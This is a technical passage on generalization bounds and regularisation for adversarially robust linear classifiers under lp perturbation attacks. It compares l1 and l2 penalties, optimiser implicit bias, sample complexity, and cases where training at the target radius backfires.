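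εW/(2√n) · max(d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1).

After multiplication by the coin tosses σᵢ, the attack contributes −ε‖w‖∗ Σσᵢ/n. This term is largest at w = 0 when the sum of the signs is positive, and at the largest ‖w‖∗ in the class when the sum is negative. The negative part of the sum averages at most √n/2, and dividing by n gives the factor 1/(2√n). The factor in d comes from the largest dual norm in the class, which is W times that factor.

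They also prove that the adversarial complexity is at least the ordinary complexity and at least 1/√2 times the extra term, so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most 1 + √2, about 2.4. Yin and colleagues had already proved upper and lower bounds for ℓ∞ attacks that match up to an unspecified constant. The lower bounds concern the largest gap between training and true error over all classifiers in the class, so a particular classifier may have a much smaller gap.

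For images with d = 784 pixels under an ℓ∞ attack, 1/r is zero, so the factor is d^(1 − 1/p). It is 1 if the hypothesis class limits the ℓ1 norm of the weights and √784 = 28 if it limits the ℓ2 norm. Under an ℓ2 attack, either limit gives a factor of 1. In general, the factor is 1 when p lies between 1 and the order of the attack norm's dual, and Awasthi and colleagues recommend choosing the regulariser from that range. With K classes, the attack term in Yin and colleagues' bound also grows like K^1.5, which is about 32 for ten classes.

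Khim and Loh limit two norms at once, which avoids the worst-case factor. If ‖w‖₂ ≤ M₂, ‖w‖∗ ≤ M∗ and every input has ℓ2 length at most B, the adversarial complexity is at most

(M₂B + εM∗/2)/√n.

Suppose that n = 60,000, B = 10, M₂ = 1, M∗ = 15, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5. At 95% confidence, the two complexity terms and the confidence term add 19 percentage points to the average ramp loss. The ordinary complexity term contributes 16 of these points, and the attack term contributes 1.2. A held-out sample of 10,000 points gives a far tighter guarantee, so the complexity bounds are more useful for deciding how to train than for certifying the trained classifier.

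### Which norm to penalise

The factors of 1 and 28 don't by themselves show that an ℓ1 penalty is better under ℓ∞ attacks, because they come from classes of very different sizes. With the same W, the ℓ2 limit allows every vector that the ℓ1 limit allows, and also some whose ℓ1 norm is 28W. For a fair comparison, each class should have its own W, just large enough for the class to contain a good classifier.

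*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for a classifier w⋆ that labels every point robustly, setting W to the relevant norm of w⋆. The result depends on how many entries of w⋆ and of the inputs are nonzero. The table shows their four cases for d = 784 under an ℓ∞ attack, when every nonzero entry has size 1 and "sparse" means 16 nonzero entries. Each cell is the upper bound on the adversarial complexity, multiplied by √n.

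| Weights w⋆ | Inputs | ℓ1 limit | ℓ2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 3007 + 392ε | 784 + 392ε |
| Sparse | Dense | 61 + 8ε | 112 + 56ε |
| Dense | Sparse | 3007 + 392ε | 112 + 392ε |
| Sparse | Sparse | 61 + 8ε | 16 + 56ε |

The attack term is never larger under the ℓ1 limit than under the ℓ2 limit, and the two are equal when the weights are dense. For dense weights and sparse inputs, the ℓ2 limit is better at every radius. When both are sparse, Tsilivis and colleagues expect the ℓ1 limit to become better as ε grows. In this example, that happens only once ε reaches 0.95, which is nearly the size of the features. With a million features, it happens at about ε = 0.035.

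These comparisons are between upper bounds, and the experiments favoured the ℓ1 norm more than the bounds do. With about 512 nonzero entries in both the weights and the inputs, the bounds slightly favour ℓ2 without an attack and predict similar results with one. In ordinary training, the method that encourages a small ℓ1 norm and the one that encourages a small ℓ2 norm generalised about equally well. In robust training with few examples, however, the gap between training and test accuracy was more than 20 percentage points larger for the ℓ2 method. As predicted, the ℓ2 method could still be better under attack when the weights were dense and the inputs very sparse.

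### The optimiser as a regulariser

Neither method in those experiments had an explicit penalty. On robustly separable data many classifiers have zero robust training error, and the choice of algorithm determines which one training approaches. Tsilivis and colleagues study steepest descent, which moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of fixed length. If an ℓr norm measures that length and the steps are infinitesimally small, training on the robust exponential loss converges in direction to the solution of

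minimise ‖w‖r subject to every robust margin being at least 1.

This is ordinary gradient descent with the ℓ2 norm and coordinate descent with the ℓ1 norm, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. For ℓ∞ attacks, coordinate descent therefore also finds the largest tolerable radius on the training set, which gradient descent can fail to find.

Generalisation also depends on how the weights are parameterised. Writing each weight as a difference of two squares, wⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ², leaves the set of possible linear classifiers unchanged, but gradient descent on a and b favours weights with a small ℓ1 norm. The proof shows only that gradient descent reaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for minimising the ℓ1 norm. In experiments with dense inputs, gradient descent on a and b generalised much better than gradient descent on w, for both dense and sparse w⋆.

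At the largest radius for which the training data are robustly separable, all these methods give the same separator, so the choice of algorithm no longer matters. The advantage of coordinate descent was larger at a quarter of that radius than at radius zero, and it disappeared as the radius approached its maximum.

### Exact errors in high dimensions

Upper bounds cannot show how much a better regulariser would gain. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) calculates the robust error itself for Gaussian inputs whose labels come from a linear classifier with random weights w⋆, possibly with noise. As n and d grow with n/d fixed, the error of the trained w depends only on the average overlap of w with w⋆, the average ℓ2 length of w and its average dual norm. A small system of equations gives all three without training. Simulations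 with 1,000 features agreed with the theory.

They add a penalty λ‖w‖ᵣʳ to the robust surrogate loss and tune λ for the lowest robust error. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ1 penalty gives lower robust error than the ℓ2 penalty when the attack radius is large and there are few training examples. With as many examples as features, the best exponent r falls gradually from 2 to 1 as the radius grows, so at intermediate radii an r of around 1.5 does better than either the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 penalty.

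The gain with few examples comes almost entirely from points that the classifier labels correctly when they are not attacked but incorrectly when they are. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, while the typical size of a score is ‖w‖₂. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is √k when w has k equal nonzero weights, and an ℓ1 penalty keeps k small when data are scarce. The robust loss already contains ε‖w‖₁, but with few examples this term is too weak to produce many zero weights.

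The ℓ1 penalty's advantage has little practical value when n/d is very small. As n/d tends to zero, both classifiers lose all overlap with w⋆ and their predictions become random. At a radius of 0.2 in the paper's scaled units, the formulas then give a robust error of about 56% with the ℓ2 penalty and 50% with the ℓ1 penalty. The advantage is useful at intermediate n/d, because the choice of penalty matters less when data is plentiful.

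The same principle applies when some features are harder to alter than others. If the attack norm is √(δᵀMδ) for a positive definite matrix M, the matching penalty is wᵀM⁻¹w, the square of the dual norm. With M = diag(1, 100), the adversary can change the second feature only a tenth as far as the first, so the penalty on its squared weight should be a hundredth as large. In simulations by Vilucchio and colleagues, this penalty gave the lowest robust error of those tested, and its advantage grew with the radius.

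### How many examples separated data need

The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, and it determines the sample size needed for the worst possible distribution. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, recall an earlier result that the VC dimension of linear classifiers is d + 1 with or without an adversary, so by this measure robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning.

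But ordinary learning is often much easier than its worst case. If a wide gap separates the classes, the maximum-margin classifier has an expected error of order 1/n, however many features there are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that an adversary can remove this advantage. For every learning algorithm and every sample size n, they construct a distribution with two properties:

- some linear classifier has zero robust error, and the ratio of the data's diameter to its ℓ2 margin stays below a constant;
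- the algorithm's expected robust error is at least a constant times d/n.

The result holds for every ℓp attack with p > 1. In the construction, the attack radius is as large as the gap between the classes allows, so only one linear classifier is perfectly robust. Many slightly tilted boundaries separate the clean points, but each leaves some of them open to attack. To find the robust classifier, the learner needs training points close to the edge of each class, and the number it needs grows with d.

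If a linear boundary still separates the two classes with a margin after the attack, the error bound can be independent of the dimension d. Let γ be the ℓ2 distance from the best boundary to the nearest perturbed point, and D the ℓ2 diameter of the perturbed data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a perceptron trained on attacked points has an expected robust error of order (D/γ)²/n.

In the earlier perceptron example from Charles and colleagues, the margin is 0.5, the radius is 0.25, and the perceptron makes at most 25 updates. If it passes once through n examples and stops at a random moment, its expected robust error is at most 25/n, or 1% for 2,500 examples. At radius 0.45, the limit rises to 841 updates, so the same 1% bound requires 84,100 examples.

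Under ℓ∞ attacks, a bound described as "independent of dimension" may still depend on the dimension d through the ℓ2 diameter D, even though d does not appear in the formula. The attack can add up to 2ε√d to D, which is 5.6 for 784 features and ε = 0.1.

### Linear and nonparametric rates

When the classes overlap, the robust error of Dohmatob's estimator exceeds that of the best linear classifier by order √(d log n/n). In the Gaussian model of Dan and colleagues, the excess is of order d/n. Without the assumption that the boundary is linear, excess error falls far more slowly as n grows. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) found the best possible rates for ℓ2 attacks when the probability of a positive label is only known to vary smoothly with the input (*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*).

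Suppose that this probability changes at a bounded rate, and that the chance of its lying within t of 1/2 is at most proportional to t. The excess error is then of order

n^(−2/(d + 2)) + ε.

With 20 features, halving the first term requires 2,048 times as much data, whereas halving √(d log n/n) for a linear classifier requires only slightly more than four times as much.

The second term never shrinks, because Zhang and colleagues compare the robust error with the lowest ordinary error. It is the extra error caused by the attack, which remains even if the distribution is known. The linear rates use the best robust linear classifier as their baseline, so they exclude this extra error and any loss from using a straight boundary where a curved one would be better.

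### When training at the target radius backfires

With few examples, training at the radius that the classifier will face can raise the robust error on new data. Suppose the positive class consists of (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the negative class of (−2, −1) and (−1, −2), all equally likely, and the attack is ℓ∞ with ε = 1.2. The classifier (1, 1) has a robust margin of 0.6 on every point, so its robust error is zero.

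We now train by gradient descent on the logistic loss, starting from zero, with (2, 1) as the only example. Ordinary training gives the direction (2, 1). At radius 1.2, its robust margins are 1.4 on the points ±(2, 1) and 0.4 on ±(1, 2), so its robust error is zero. Training at radius 1.2 gives the direction (1, 0). Its robust margins on the same two pairs are 0.8 and −0.2, so half of all new points are robust errors.

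Robust training drops the second feature because its value in the single example is 1, which is less than the training radius of 1.2. The feature is worth keeping because its average size over the whole distribution is 1.5. Training at any radius below 2/3 would have kept enough weight on it to avoid the errors. Once the sample contains both kinds of point, both methods find (1, 1) and the problem disappears. With n random examples, the expected robust error is 2^(−n) after training at radius 1.2 and zero after ordinary training.

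An ℓ1 penalty can cause the same mistake. Coordinate descent on this example finds (1, 0) at any training radius, even zero.

The effect can persist in larger samples. One example has two Gaussian classes with 100 independent features, each with mean ±0.3 and variance 1, and an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.15. With the covariance known, the method of Dan and colleagues multiplies each training point by its ±1 label, averages the results, and soft-thresholds the average at the training radius. With 20 examples, the robust error is about 13% for a training radius of zero and 15% for a radius of 0.15. With 200 examples, it is about 7% and 9%. Thresholding increases the error here because it only shrinks the signal relative to the sampling noise. Both errors approach 6.7% as the sample grows, because all the features have the same mean and the best direction does not depend on the radius.

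Thresholding gives the lower robust error on a large enough sample when some features are too weak to remain useful under the attack, as in the earlier Gaussian example with mean (2, 0.5).

The training radius is therefore best treated as a tuning parameter, separate from the evaluation radius. In their 2026 paper on consistent attacks, Vilucchio and colleagues make this separation and also allow the training attack to use a different norm. A practitioner can train at several radii between zero and the target, with both ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties, choose the classifier with the lowest robust error at the target radius on validation data, and then certify it on a separate held-out sample. If there are too few points for two samples, the same sample can be used for selection and certification, but the certificate then needs the larger allowance for comparing several candidates.
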